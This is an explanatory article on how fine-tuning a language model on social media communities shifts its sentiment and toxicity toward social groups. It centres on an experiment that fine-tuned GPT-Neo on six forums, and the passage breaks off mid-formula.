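# Sentiment and toxicity bias in language models fine-tuned on social media data

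## How social media text shapes a model, and how bias in its output is scored

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers often train an existing model further on posts from Reddit, Twitter (now X) or an internet forum, after which its output resembles those posts in vocabulary and tone. It can also pick up their attitudes towards women, Muslims, gay people, the poor and other groups. Researchers look for such attitudes mainly by generating many texts about each group and scoring them for sentiment (how positive or negative a text is) and toxicity (how likely it is to be abusive, rude or hateful).

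### Next-word prediction and further training

The pieces that a model predicts are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "This is preposterous!" comes to six tokens in an example from Chang and Bergen's *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on what models write, because the long word splits into three. A model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of 30,000 to 250,000 tokens, and at each step it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Most setups for open-ended writing pick partly at random, with likelier tokens standing a better chance, so the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

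$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

During pre-training, the first and largest round of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) so as to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, give the usual form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

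The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, fair or polite.

Training on a forum applies the same rule to a narrower body of text. Because the probabilities of successive words multiply, small changes in them produce large changes in the probability of a phrase. Suppose a stock complaint is four tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.1, given the tokens before it. The whole phrase then has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If training doubles each token's probability to 0.2, the phrase becomes sixteen times as likely.

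A model picks up attitudes in the same way, because the probability of each word depends on the words before it. Take an imaginary forum for landlords whose members usually follow a mention of tenants with a grievance about unpaid rent. Training on their posts makes a grievance more probable after the word "tenants", even if the words of the grievance become no more common overall. In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) fine-tuned one model on the posts of six communities. They argue that a model also picks up associations from beyond the sentences that mention a group, and they count this as a reason to question a model rather than simply score the posts. It is also a complication, because the model uses the same parameters for every prediction, so what the landlords' model writes about tenants may be partly shaped by the forum's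 threads on plumbing or tax, or by text from long before the forum.

The text a model learned from before fine-tuning probably includes social media too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) points out that most sequences of even three or four words are rare, so a model needs an enormous amount of text to estimate their probabilities. People writing online, including in social media comments, made that amount available. Fine-tuning on one forum therefore changes the mix of text the model has learned from more than it adds a new kind. Some bias may already be present, so a study needs to score the model both before and after fine-tuning.

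Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The base model is the pre-trained model before any training on the social media dataset, and fine-tuning it on the posts of one online community produces a community model. Fine-tuning includes both supervised fine-tuning and continual pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are pairs of an instruction and a desired response, and the loss measures how well the model predicts the response. In continual pre-training, the data are raw text, without instructions or labelled answers, and the model still learns to predict the next token. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) found that continual pre-training on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and reviews improved results on eight classification tasks, both when labelled examples were plentiful and when they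 were scarce. Names for this kind of training vary, and *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test models' reasoning, uses "mid-training" for a late part of pre-training on a smaller, typically specialised set of texts.

According to Chen and colleagues, the main risk of continual pre-training is catastrophic forgetting, in which new updates overwrite abilities the model already had. Many models have also been trained on human preferences, which is meant to discourage harmful or biased replies. If such a model becomes ruder after training on a few million forum posts, it may have learned rudeness from the posts, lost some of the effect of its preference training, or both.

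### Why developers use forum text

On forums, people reply to one another in slang about recent events, which encyclopedias and news archives mostly lack. Wald and Pfahler note that developers of dialogue systems often use social media datasets for this reason, even though much of the content is unchecked and some of it is toxic. The text also has commercial value. The Straits Times reported in *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) that Reddit's shares had their worst fall ever in the summer of 2026, after an earnings report with no new agreements to license data for AI.

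A newer use of these models, in social science, is to simulate how members of a community would respond. Commercial chatbots suit this purpose poorly because, as *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) notes, they often avoid giving personal opinions on controversial subjects. Telling a model which community to imitate is easy but unreliable. In *Handle with CARE* (2026), which tested simulated reactions to 2,194 posts in 207 subreddits (Reddit's topic-based communities), naming the community did not consistently make the reactions more faithful. Fine-tuning on social media users' histories worked better in the *Cookbook*'s tests, where it raised the models' average score on a benchmark of agreement with human opinions. However, one model that started with a high score showed no improvement or a slight decline.

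Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole procedure in *RedditPersona*. They collected some 16 million comments from 112 subreddits on urban well-being and grouped the users in five ways, such as by subreddit or by who replied to whom. For each grouping, they fine-tuned a small IBM model on the ten largest communities. Each training example included the community's name, a post with some of the comments under it, and a member's actual reply as the target. They then compared the mix of positive and negative sentiment in generated replies with the mix in real comments, using a measure that equals 0 when the two are identical. The base model scored 0.30, and the five fine-tuned versions scored between 0.07 and 0.11.

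The fine-tuned models came much closer to the mood of real Reddit comments. But a version that treated all the comments as one community scored 0.09, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning how Reddit users write in general. The comparison also doesn't show how the models write about particular social groups, since text with the same overall mood can express very different attitudes to them.

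### What counts as bias

Researchers in this field have used "bias" to mean many things. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias and found that many did not explain which behaviour was harmful, in what way, or to whom. They sorted the papers using an older distinction between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, as when software that screens job applications favours one group. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist.

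Research on community models deals almost entirely with representational bias, the unequal portrayal of comparable social groups in text. Evidence of this bias does not establish allocational harm, such as someone losing a job or a loan. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in NLP and found that about a fifth gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. They also argue that unequal portrayal is harmful in its own right, because language is one way people pass on beliefs about social groups and justify hierarchies between them.

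Deciding what counts as "comparable" in the definition requires a moral judgement that a score cannot supply. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a large collection of prompts for testing models, includes prompts about fascism and other political ideologies but does not treat negative text about fascism as bias. Few readers would object to that, but there is more room to argue about whether equal treatment means equal scores for pairs such as landlords and tenants, or the rich and the poor.

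### The template test

The standard way to measure representational bias in generated text goes back to *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* by Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019). They wrote ten prompt templates, or fixed openings with a slot for a group. Five concerned respect ("XYZ was known for") and five concerned work ("XYZ had a job as"). They filled the slot with "the woman", "the man", "the Black person", "the White person", "the gay person" or "the straight person", and the model completed the sentence. They generated 500 texts about respect and 500 about work for each group, or 6,000 texts from each model.

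The large number matters because each completion is a random draw, and a single vile or charming sentence reveals little about what the model usually writes. The next step is to score every text and take the average for each group. If $s_{g,i}$ is the score of the $i$-th text about group $g$, and there are $n$ such texts, the group's average is

$$\bar{s}_g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{g,i}$$

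The openings differ only in the group's name, so a difference between two groups' average scores must come from the name, chance in the sampling, or errors in the scoring.

Sheng and colleagues found that GPT-2 wrote more negatively about Black people than about White people, and more negatively about gay people than about straight people, both in sentences about respect and in sentences about work. For gender, it wrote more negatively about men in the sentences about respect and about women in the sentences about work, where "prostitute" was a frequent completion. A test with only one kind of sentence would have given a misleading result about gender.

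Dhamala and colleagues object more broadly that handwritten templates can misstate how much bias a model shows in ordinary use and can miss forms of bias that their writers did not think of. They instead use 23,679 prompts cut from the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences. Natural sentences about different groups also differ in subject matter, which makes the groups harder to compare. To keep occupation from distorting the comparison between men and women, for instance, they took all their gender prompts from articles about actors. Templates are less realistic but allow a cleaner comparison, and most studies of community models have accepted that tradeoff.

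### Sentiment, toxicity and regard

A sentiment score rates how positive or negative a text is, usually from -1 to 1. VADER, a common tool, looks up each word in a list of positive and negative words and adjusts the total with rules for context. A toxicity score estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to be abusive, rude or hateful. It generally comes from a classifier, a model trained on comments that people have labelled. Sheng and colleagues introduced a further measure called regard, which is how favourably a text presents the person or group it mentions, whatever its overall sentiment.

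Sentiment, toxicity and regard can differ widely for the same text, as in this invented sentence from the landlords' forum: "We had a lovely, happy summer once the tenants had gone." Its sentiment is positive because of "lovely" and "happy", and its toxicity is close to 0 because it contains no insult, threat or obscenity. Its regard for tenants is negative because their absence is what made the summer pleasant. In a community whose members swear at one another affectionately, toxicity scores may be high while regard is positive.

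The choice between measuring sentiment and regard matters more for some subjects than for others. Sheng and colleagues asked people to label texts for both, with the group's name hidden. The two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.95 for sentences about respect and 0.70 for sentences about work (1 would mean that they ranked the texts identically). Descriptions of character tend to use openly positive or negative adjectives, whereas a job title can be neutral in wording and still carry a stigma. Two popular sentiment tools rated as neutral a sentence about someone who had worked as a pimp for 15 years. A study that measures only sentiment can therefore understate bias, especially when a stereotype concerns people's jobs.

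### Level and group gap

Fine-tuning can change a model's scores in two ways, whatever the measure. It can change the level, which is the average score over all groups, and it can change the group gap, which is the difference between the average scores for two groups. The figures below are invented toxicity scores for a base model and for the same model after fine-tuning on the landlords' forum.

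| Prompts about | Base model | Community model |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Landlords | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The level rises from 0.12 to 0.42, so the community model is far more toxic. The group gap stays at 0.04, so the change in gap is zero, and fine-tuning on the forum has raised toxicity equally for both groups. If the community model had instead scored 0.16 for tenants and 0.04 for landlords, its level would have fallen to 0.10 while the gap tripled to 0.12. A reader who saw only the overall average would mistake that model for an improvement.

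A high level of negative sentiment or toxicity means unpleasant output for anyone who uses the model, while the gap between groups measures unequal portrayal. Because communities differ in how much their members curse and complain, Wald and Pfahler mostly avoid comparing raw scores between models. They compare groups within each model, then compare those differences across models.

### Whose bias, and against whom

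In this research, "population" can refer to four different groups of people. In the imaginary example, landlords wrote the data, the output describes tenants, a student looking for a room asks the finished chatbot questions, and paid raters decide whether its answers are rude. A classifier trained on earlier raters' labels may be used instead of paid raters.

The people who wrote the data are seldom a representative sample of their community, let alone of the public. Ghaffari and colleagues, for example, included only users with at least ten comments across two or more subreddits, which excludes people who read but rarely post. Wald and Pfahler caution that a community model reflects the members' collective output and should not be used to judge any individual member.

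The template test varies only the people described in the output, so it can miss a system that portrays a group fairly but serves users from that group badly. Wald and Pfahler cite an experiment in which Liu and colleagues varied the dialect of the user's messages instead of naming racial groups. They gave dialogue models messages in standard English and in African-American English, and compared the replies for sentiment, politeness and variety. Blodgett and colleagues complain that papers use "racial bias" both for bias expressed in a text and for bias against the text's author.

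The people who judge the output also affect the result. Blodgett and colleagues describe a study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators labelled tweets for toxicity. Annotators who were first told about possible dialect differences were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African-American English as offensive.

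## One model fine-tuned on six online communities

Wald and Pfahler fine-tuned a separate copy of one model on each of six social media datasets, then gave all the copies the same prompts to find out whether the datasets produced different biases. Their paper grew out of Wald's bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Dortmund (2022), which describes the procedure in more detail.

Guo and colleagues had already taken a similar approach to the press, fine-tuning one model for each of ten US news outlets. They compared these models with one another but not with the original model. Wald argued that they should have made that comparison too. The Dortmund experiment therefore includes the base model as well as the six community models fine-tuned from it.

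### The base model

The base model was GPT-Neo 1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. It is old and small by the standards of 2026 and can do little beyond producing fluent text. Its documentation page, EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo 1.3B*, lists a score of 24.8% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score about 25%. The model solved fewer than one in 200 of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

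GPT-Neo's weak reasoning matters little in an experiment on forum replies, and its simpler training is an advantage. EleutherAI trained it only to predict the next token, without the later training on human preferences that makes newer chatbots polite. If a community model is ruder than GPT-Neo, it cannot be because fine-tuning undid preference training. But the experiment cannot show how much a modern chatbot would change after training on the same posts.

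### The six datasets

Wald and Pfahler chose two datasets on each of three themes: money, COVID-19 and religion.

| Dataset | Contents | Post-and-reply pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WallStreetBets | A subreddit about trading shares and options, December 2020 to February 2021 | 1,946,825 |
| Cryptocurrency | Several subreddits about cryptocurrency, August 2021 | 1,491,535 |
| COVID | Posts and comments from all of Reddit that mention COVID-19 | 2,814,066 |
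| NoNewNormal | A subreddit opposed to pandemic restrictions, over its whole existence of about a year | 1,993,821 |
| Ummah | A Muslim forum | 1,910,566 |
| ChristianChat | A Christian forum | 2,448,010 |

The word "community" fits some of these better than others. The people in the COVID dataset share a subject and perhaps nothing else, while NoNewNormal was a single forum with a cause. Reddit later banned it for flooding other subreddits, not for false claims about the virus, according to Engadget's *Reddit offers a non-response to uproar over COVID-19 misinformation*.

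The two religious forums are not a cross-section of believers either. Researchers had gathered the data in connection with *Me, myself and the other* (Elwert, Tabti and Pfahler, 2020), a study of conservative German Evangelical and Salafist forums (Salafism is a strict movement within Sunni Islam). The Ummah model's output is therefore weak evidence about Muslims in general, as the ChristianChat model's output is about Christians.

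Wald removed formatting, emojis and most bot comments, then matched each comment to the post that started its thread. Each training example paired one post with one comment on it, separated by a special marker so that the model would learn where a post ends and a reply begins. Wald cut examples off after 128 tokens.

These choices affect what a model can learn from a forum. A post with a hundred comments appears in a hundred examples, so a few popular threads can make up a large share of the training data. Because the post comes first, a post of more than 128 tokens leaves no room for the reply. On a forum where people open threads with long posts, the model would learn more from those posts than from the replies.

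Wald trained on each dataset for two epochs, or two full passes through the data. More epochs would have cost more, and models trained for longer tended to ignore the prompt and write only about the forum's favourite subjects, which made it impossible to compare what they wrote about different groups. After two epochs, the replies reflected the community and still answered the prompt.

Fine-tuning on the largest dataset, with two passes and no more than 128 tokens per example, used at most 720 million tokens. That is less than 0.2% of the 380 billion tokens GPT-Neo had already trained on, so much of what a community model writes could still come from its pre-training.

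### Prompts and scores

Wald and Pfahler wrote six prompt templates in the style of forum posts. Two are statements ("I am (a) XYZ" and "My friends are XYZ"). The other four are questions about what the model thinks of a group, what its opinion of the group is, how it would describe the group, and how members of the group earn money. A community model replies to the post, which is closer to how people would use it than finishing a sentence, as in the older template test by Sheng and colleagues.

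The statements test something slightly different from the questions. "I am a Muslim" identifies the user as a member of the group, so a hostile reply insults the user as well as portraying the group unfavourably. The averages combine replies to statements and questions.

The prompts cover 15 groups in five categories:

- women, men and transgender people;
- Asian, Black and White people;
- asexual, bisexual, heterosexual and gay people;
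- Christians, Jews and Muslims;
- poor people and rich people.

For each group, Wald chose between three and ten labels, such as "girl" and "female" for women. Every label had to occur in all six datasets, so that replies would not depend only on what GPT-Neo had learned before fine-tuning. This requirement helps less with rare labels, because a label that occurs a handful of times in two million examples can meet it while giving the model little forum data to learn from.

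Some labels also match their groups only loosely. "American" and "European" count as labels for White people, and "Chinese" and "Indian" as labels for Asians, so the race scores partly reflect opinions about countries. The labels for religious groups include "Islam", "Judaism" and "Christianity", so an attack on a doctrine lowers the score of the people who hold it. This matters on forums where theology is a main subject.

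The 266 grammatical combinations of template and label served as prompts. Each of the seven models produced 50 replies of 25 to 50 words to every prompt, for 13,300 texts per model and 93,100 in total.

Wald and Pfahler scored each text for sentiment with VADER, the word-list tool, and for toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier. Detoxify gives a general toxicity score and separate scores for subtypes such as threats, insults and identity attacks (abuse aimed at someone's race, religion or other identity). For each model and group, they calculated the average $\bar{s}_g$ from the template test, once with VADER's scores and once with Detoxify's.

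With seven models and 15 groups, this gives 105 average sentiment scores and 105 average toxicity scores. Every text counts equally, so the averages for groups with more labels are based on more texts. For example, Muslims have three labels and gay people have ten.

### What each model wrote

The table gives some of the average sentiment scores, from highest to lowest for each model, with Wald and Pfahler's main conclusion about it.

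| Model | Selected average sentiment scores | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (base) | Rich 0.427, women 0.344, Asian 0.316, White 0.224, Muslim 0.170, Black 0.154, poor 0.007 | Most positive overall, with large gaps |
| Cryptocurrency | Jewish 0.227, poor 0.171, Muslim 0.157 | Most even |
| WallStreetBets | Jewish 0.078, poor -0.019, transgender -0.052, Muslim -0.066 | Most toxic by far |
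| COVID | Men -0.057, poor -0.088, Black -0.110 | Negative, especially about Black people |
| NoNewNormal | Christian 0.119, Muslim -0.018, Jewish -0.028 | Favours Christians, most hostile to Jews |
| Ummah | Christian 0.174 | Nearly even across religions |
| ChristianChat | Rich 0.335, Christian 0.316, Asian 0.313, poor 0.205, gay 0.129, Muslim 0.080 | Warm to Christians, cool to Muslims |

Almost every text the WallStreetBets model produced contained abuse or mentioned banning someone from Reddit, and the model wrote 18 of the 20 most toxic texts in the experiment. Its average toxicity for prompts about gay people was 0.506, the highest for any model and any group. Its sentiment score for the group it wrote about most positively was only about as high as the Cryptocurrency model's score for its lowest-scoring group.

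The Cryptocurrency model was also more toxic and less positive than GPT-Neo, but its sentiment varied little between groups. Its scores were almost the same for all four sexual orientations, and it wrote only slightly more negatively about Muslims and poor people than about other groups. Both datasets come from Reddit forums about making money, so platform and broad topic do not determine how a community model will write. Small sentiment gaps do not rule out stereotypes, however. Wald read 50 of the Cryptocurrency model's replies about girls, and about a third concerned looks.

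The two COVID-19 models scored low on sentiment for most groups, though neither was as abusive as the WallStreetBets model. The COVID model's average sentiment score for Black people, -0.110, was the lowest in the experiment, and its texts about Black people were also relatively toxic. It was the only model that wrote more negatively about men than about women or transgender people.

Wald and Pfahler found more anti-Jewish bias in the NoNewNormal model than in any other. They speculate that people who deny the pandemic may be more likely to believe other conspiracy theories, many of which are antisemitic. The scores partly support this. The model wrote much more positively about Christians than about Jews (a difference of 0.147), but its scores for Jews and Muslims differed by only 0.010. Identity attacks on Jews were also about as strong in the WallStreetBets model (0.073) as in the NoNewNormal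 model (0.071). These figures fit a dislike of religious minorities about as well as they fit hostility to Jews in particular.

The religious forums produced the clearest contrast. The ChristianChat model scored 0.316 for Christians and 0.080 for Muslims, a gap of 0.236. The Ummah model's scores for the three religions were close together, and the highest was for Christians, so fine-tuning on a religious forum evidently does not always make a model favour that forum's religion. Ummah's lowest score of all 15 groups was for gay people, who also scored low in the ChristianChat model, at 0.129.

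Wald also tested whether replies differ when a prompt labels a group with a noun instead of an adjective. Some psychologists hold that nouns encourage people to see members of a group as all alike more than adjectives do. Six prompts used "Jewish" and six matching prompts used "Jew" or "Jews". Replies to the prompts with the adjective were more positive by 0.020 and less toxic by 0.015. These differences fit the theory, but they are small and come from one group. "Jew" also has a history as an insult that most nouns for groups do not share.

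### The argument that the datasets caused the differences

All six community models started from the same parameters and went through the same training procedure. They answered the same prompts, and the same tools scored their replies. Wald and Pfahler therefore conclude that the differences in bias "must be attributed to the differences in datasets".

Comparing versions of one model fine-tuned on different communities shows the effect of the fine-tuning data much more clearly than comparing two finished chatbots, which may differ in size, pre-training and many other respects. The larger datasets did give their models more training, and the COVID model saw almost twice as many examples as the Cryptocurrency model. But the amount of training can't explain the differences between the WallStreetBets, NoNewNormal and Ummah models, whose datasets are within 5% of one another in size. The first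 produced a large amount of abuse, the second favored Christians, and the third treated religions nearly evenly.

#### One training run per dataset

Some of the differences between the models were also due to chance. A number called the seed sets the random elements of fine-tuning, such as the order of the training examples. Training the same model on the same data with a new seed gives a slightly different result. Wald trained one model per dataset, so nobody knows how much two WallStreetBets models would have differed. Generating 50 replies to each prompt reduces the effect of randomness in the replies but not in the training, because all 50 come from the same training run.

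Research on other systems suggests that the random seed can affect how a model treats different groups more than it affects general performance. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), Baldini and colleagues trained classifiers to detect toxic text. One classifier's accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, but a measure of its unfairness between religious groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Depending on the seed, it was among the best or the worst models in the comparison.

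*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports a larger effect in speech recognition. The team fine-tuned a model six times with different seeds and counted its errors in transcribing speakers from different groups. On recordings like those in the training data, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other, but on a different collection they were as much as 8.57 points apart. The team also varied how heavily the model compressed the audio. On their main measure of inequality between ethnic groups, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation and compression for 8.3%. For gaps by age and gender, however, compression mattered much more than the seed. The seed's effect shrank when the team roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied.

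More reassuringly, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases, the errors of judgement known from psychology, in language models trained on the same instructions with three random seeds. The scores varied moderately between seeds, but averaging them revealed stable patterns.

None of these experiments used forum posts or scored the sentiment of replies, so they do not give a margin of error for the Dortmund results, but they do suggest which results to trust. A different seed seems very unlikely to have made the WallStreetBets model polite. ChristianChat's gap of 0.236 between Christians and Muslims is also large compared with most of the others, although only repeated runs could confirm it. A difference of 0.010, like the one between Jews and Muslims in the NoNewNormal model, may well be noise.

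#### Differences in topic

Even if every difference survived repeated training, it would follow only that the datasets caused the differences, not that the members' attitudes did. Datasets also differ in their subjects, their dates, the length of their posts and how strictly moderators enforce the rules. Wald makes this point about the two COVID-19 models. People who discuss a disease mention symptoms and death, and VADER counts such words as negative regardless of who is ill.

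The COVID dataset comes from all over Reddit rather than from a group with a shared grievance, yet its model had some of the lowest sentiment scores in the experiment. This fits the idea that the subject lowered the scores, but Reddit users in general may also be gloomier than the writers of GPT-Neo's pre-training text. A dataset of Reddit posts from the same months on subjects other than COVID would have helped to separate the two explanations.

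The topic of the posts can also create a gap between groups. Black Americans died of COVID-19 at higher rates than White Americans, and posts deploring this put words about death near words about Black people. A model that learns this association will score badly for sentiment about Black people even if it has learned no hostility. That could explain part of the COVID model's score of -0.110. It is a poor explanation for the model's higher toxicity towards Black people, because sympathetic posts about deaths do not usually contain abuse.

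Comparing models fine-tuned on datasets with the same theme offers a partial check. The two finance models differ sharply from each other, as do the two religious models. However, datasets that share a theme can still differ in content. WallStreetBets and the cryptocurrency forums discuss different investments at different times, and the WallStreetBets data include the frenzy over GameStop shares in January 2021, an atypical period for the forum.

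### Patterns shared with the base model

In all seven models, including GPT-Neo, prompts about gay people produced the highest average toxicity of any group. Every model also wrote much more positively about rich people than about poor people. This gap was largest in GPT-Neo, at 0.420, so fine-tuning on the finance communities did not widen it. In the ChristianChat model, the gap was 0.130.

Other patterns appeared in almost all the models. Texts about Black people had the lowest sentiment of the three racial groups, texts about Muslims tended to have the lowest of the three religions, and texts about transgender and asexual people often mentioned mental illness. Wald reports that texts about Asians had the highest sentiment of the racial groups in all the models, but elsewhere describes the NoNewNormal model as biased against Asians. This is one of several inconsistencies in the reported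 results.

GPT-Neo had not yet been trained on the six datasets, so its biases must have come from somewhere else. An obvious candidate is its pre-training text, the Pile, which combines 22 sources. In *The Pile* (2021), Gao, Biderman and colleagues checked which words tend to occur in the same sentences as the names of groups. Among racial groups, the words around phrases such as "black man" had the lowest average sentiment, at -0.15. Sentiment was higher around the equivalent phrases for White people and higher still for Asians. GPT-Neo's replies put the three groups in the same order.

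For religion, the match is only partial. *The Pile* reports higher sentiment around "Christian" than around "Muslim", and GPT-Neo also wrote more positively about Christians than about Muslims. But *The Pile* reports the lowest sentiment around "Jew", while GPT-Neo wrote more positively about Jews than about Muslims. The comparison is rough because the analysis of the Pile used a different sentiment tool and counted single words, while the experiment averaged replies to several labels.

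Shared patterns could also come from the scoring. VADER scores "poor" as negative and "rich" as positive, Detoxify tends to rate "gay" as toxic, and replies often repeat a word from the prompt. Wald acknowledges that this may have exaggerated the gap between rich and poor. The six communities might also hold similar views on these subjects, and fine-tuning would then have reinforced what GPT-Neo had already learned. Wald and Pfahler accept that they cannot fully separate the bias of a dataset from that of the base model, even with scores for both.

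Differences in prompt format also make it harder to compare the community models with GPT-Neo. The community models received each prompt with markers that identify it as a post awaiting a reply. GPT-Neo was not trained on the marker between post and reply, so Wald gave it the prompt as plain text. A community model answers "What do you think about women?" as a forum member would, whereas GPT-Neo continues the text, perhaps with an answer, another question or the opening of an article.

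Fine-tuning appeared to make the models more negative and more toxic. Wald suggests that GPT-Neo was more polite because much of its pre-training text came from academic sources. That may be true, although EleutherAI warns that the Pile, the dataset GPT-Neo was pre-trained on, contains profanity and other abrasive language. Articles are also more restrained than forum replies, so some of the apparent effect may come from asking GPT-Neo to continue a text and the fine-tuned models to join a conversation.

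Seemingly minor features of a test can change the measured gap between groups as well as the overall level of toxicity. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) used Detoxify to score texts by GPT-2, an older model of similar size to GPT-Neo. With prompts from Wikipedia, texts of ten tokens were 1.07 times as toxic for women as for men, and the ratio rose to 1.43 at 50 tokens. With short handwritten templates, the ratio was 1.27 at ten tokens. In one comparison, making the model's choice of words less random reversed the gap. The study did not compare replies with continuations, so the effect of that difference on the Dortmund experiment is unknown.

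The problem does not affect comparisons among the six community models, because they all received prompts in the same form. A fair baseline for them would be GPT-Neo fine-tuned on a broad mixture of forum posts and prompted with the same markers. Ghaffari and colleagues took a similar approach when they treated all their Reddit commenters as one community. Comparison with this baseline would have shown how much of the added negativity came from learning to write like a forum member and how much from learning to write like a member of WallStreetBets.

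## Separating a community's general tone from its treatment of groups

Most of the six community models write more negatively than GPT-Neo, their base model, but a more negative tone does not necessarily mean wider gaps between groups. Wald and Pfahler published an average score for every model and group, and subtracting these averages separates the two effects. The gaps, changes in gap, levels and margins of error below are new calculations from their averages, not results they reported.

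### Calculating the change in gap

Let $\bar{s}_{m,a}$ be model $m$'s average score for group $a$. The model's gap between groups $a$ and $b$ is

$$G_m(a,b) = \bar{s}_{m,a} - \bar{s}_{m,b}$$

and the change in gap is

$$\Delta G_m(a,b) = G_m(a,b) - G_{\text{base}}(a,b)$$

The table applies the formula to average sentiment for Christians and Muslims.

| Model | Christians | Muslims | Gap | Change in gap |
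|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (base) | 0.300 | 0.170 | 0.130 | |
| NoNewNormal | 0.119 | -0.018 | 0.137 | +0.007 |
| WallStreetBets | -0.059 | -0.066 | 0.007 | -0.123 |
| ChristianChat | 0.316 | 0.080 | 0.236 | +0.106 |

Fine-tuning on NoNewNormal changed the model's general tone but barely changed its treatment of Christians relative to Muslims. Average sentiment fell by 0.181 for Christians and by 0.188 for Muslims, so the model's text about both groups is much more negative than GPT-Neo's but favours Christians by about as much. GPT-Neo had almost the same gap before fine-tuning, so anyone who looked only at the fine-tuned model's gap of 0.137 might wrongly blame the forum for it.

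Fine-tuning on ChristianChat changed how the model treated the two groups. The average for Christians barely moved, while the average for Muslims fell by 0.090. After fine-tuning on WallStreetBets, both averages fell, but the one for Christians fell further, so the gap almost closed. Few people would call the smaller gap an improvement for Muslims, because the model produces more hostile text about them than it did before fine-tuning.

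### Rich and poor

Fine-tuning on social media reduced bias in all six community models, as measured by the gap in average sentiment toward rich and poor people. GPT-Neo's average sentiment was 0.420 higher for rich people than for poor people, and the community models' gaps ranged from 0.086 to 0.265.

However, the gap narrowed differently in the two models. In the ChristianChat model, the average for poor people rose from 0.007 to 0.205 and the average for rich people fell from 0.427 to 0.335. In the WallStreetBets model, the average for poor people hardly changed, while the average for rich people fell to about 0.16.

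Wald and Pfahler remark that the finance communities turned out to be less biased against poor people, not more. The finance models are less biased than GPT-Neo, but so is the ChristianChat model, whose gap of 0.130 is smaller than the WallStreetBets model's gap of about 0.18.

Because the gap shrank in all six models, they may also share some cause other than their datasets. Replies that repeat the words "poor" and "rich" add to the gap, and GPT-Neo, which continued the prompts instead of answering them, may have repeated those words more often than the community models did. The gap would then shrink in every community model without any change in attitude. Counting how often each model's replies contain the two words would test this.

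Even a real rise in sentiment may leave a stereotype in place. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compared interviews of speakers of that dialect to imitations written by three models. GPT-4o-mini's sentences had an average VADER score of 0.260, against 0.135 for the real interviews. Yet the models' text repeatedly mentioned absent fathers, gangs and poverty, and its more cheerful passages were often about escaping through basketball or the army. Fine-tuning on a forum whose members write warmly about the poor as objects of charity could similarly close a sentiment gap while leaving the stereotype in place.

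### Toxicity by religion, race and class

The next table gives each model's toxicity level, which is the average over all 15 groups, and four gaps between groups. A positive gap means that text about the group named first is more toxic.

| Model | Level | Jewish minus Christian | Muslim minus Christian | Black minus White | Poor minus rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (base) | 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.051 |
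| Cryptocurrency | 0.159 | -0.030 | -0.011 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| WallStreetBets | 0.403 | -0.054 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| COVID | 0.139 | -0.028 | -0.002 | 0.009 | 0.037 |
| NoNewNormal | 0.204 | 0.090 | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Ummah | 0.079 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.032 |
| ChristianChat | 0.062 | 0.028 | 0.038 | -0.010 | 0.014 |

The toxicity level rose in every community model, though by only 0.002 in ChristianChat's case. In absolute value, 10 of the 24 gaps between groups in the community models are larger than GPT-Neo's and 14 are smaller. The effect of fine-tuning on each gap depended on the dataset and the pair of groups, so "fine-tuning increased bias" is too simple a summary, even before allowing for noise.

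The NoNewNormal model's gaps widened for Jews, Muslims and Black people, while its gap between poor and rich people nearly disappeared. A single bias score averaged over all these pairs would hide that the changes went in opposite directions.

The sign of a gap matters too. GPT-Neo's text was more toxic about Jews than about Christians by 0.025, whereas the WallStreetBets model's text was more toxic about Christians by 0.054. The gap changed direction and more than doubled in size, but the change of -0.079 could be misread as a reduction in bias.

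The NoNewNormal model treated Jews more unequally, but the WallStreetBets model was more toxic when prompted about them. Its average toxicity for prompts about Jews was 0.342, against 0.197 for the NoNewNormal model.

### When abuse of everyone hides a gap

A gap can shrink merely because a model abuses everyone. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a community model's replies are all-purpose insults with an average score of $h$, whatever the prompt, and that the rest are exactly like the base model's replies. The average for group $a$ is then

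$$\bar{s}_{m,a} = (1-p)\,\bar{s}_{\text{base},a} + p\,h$$

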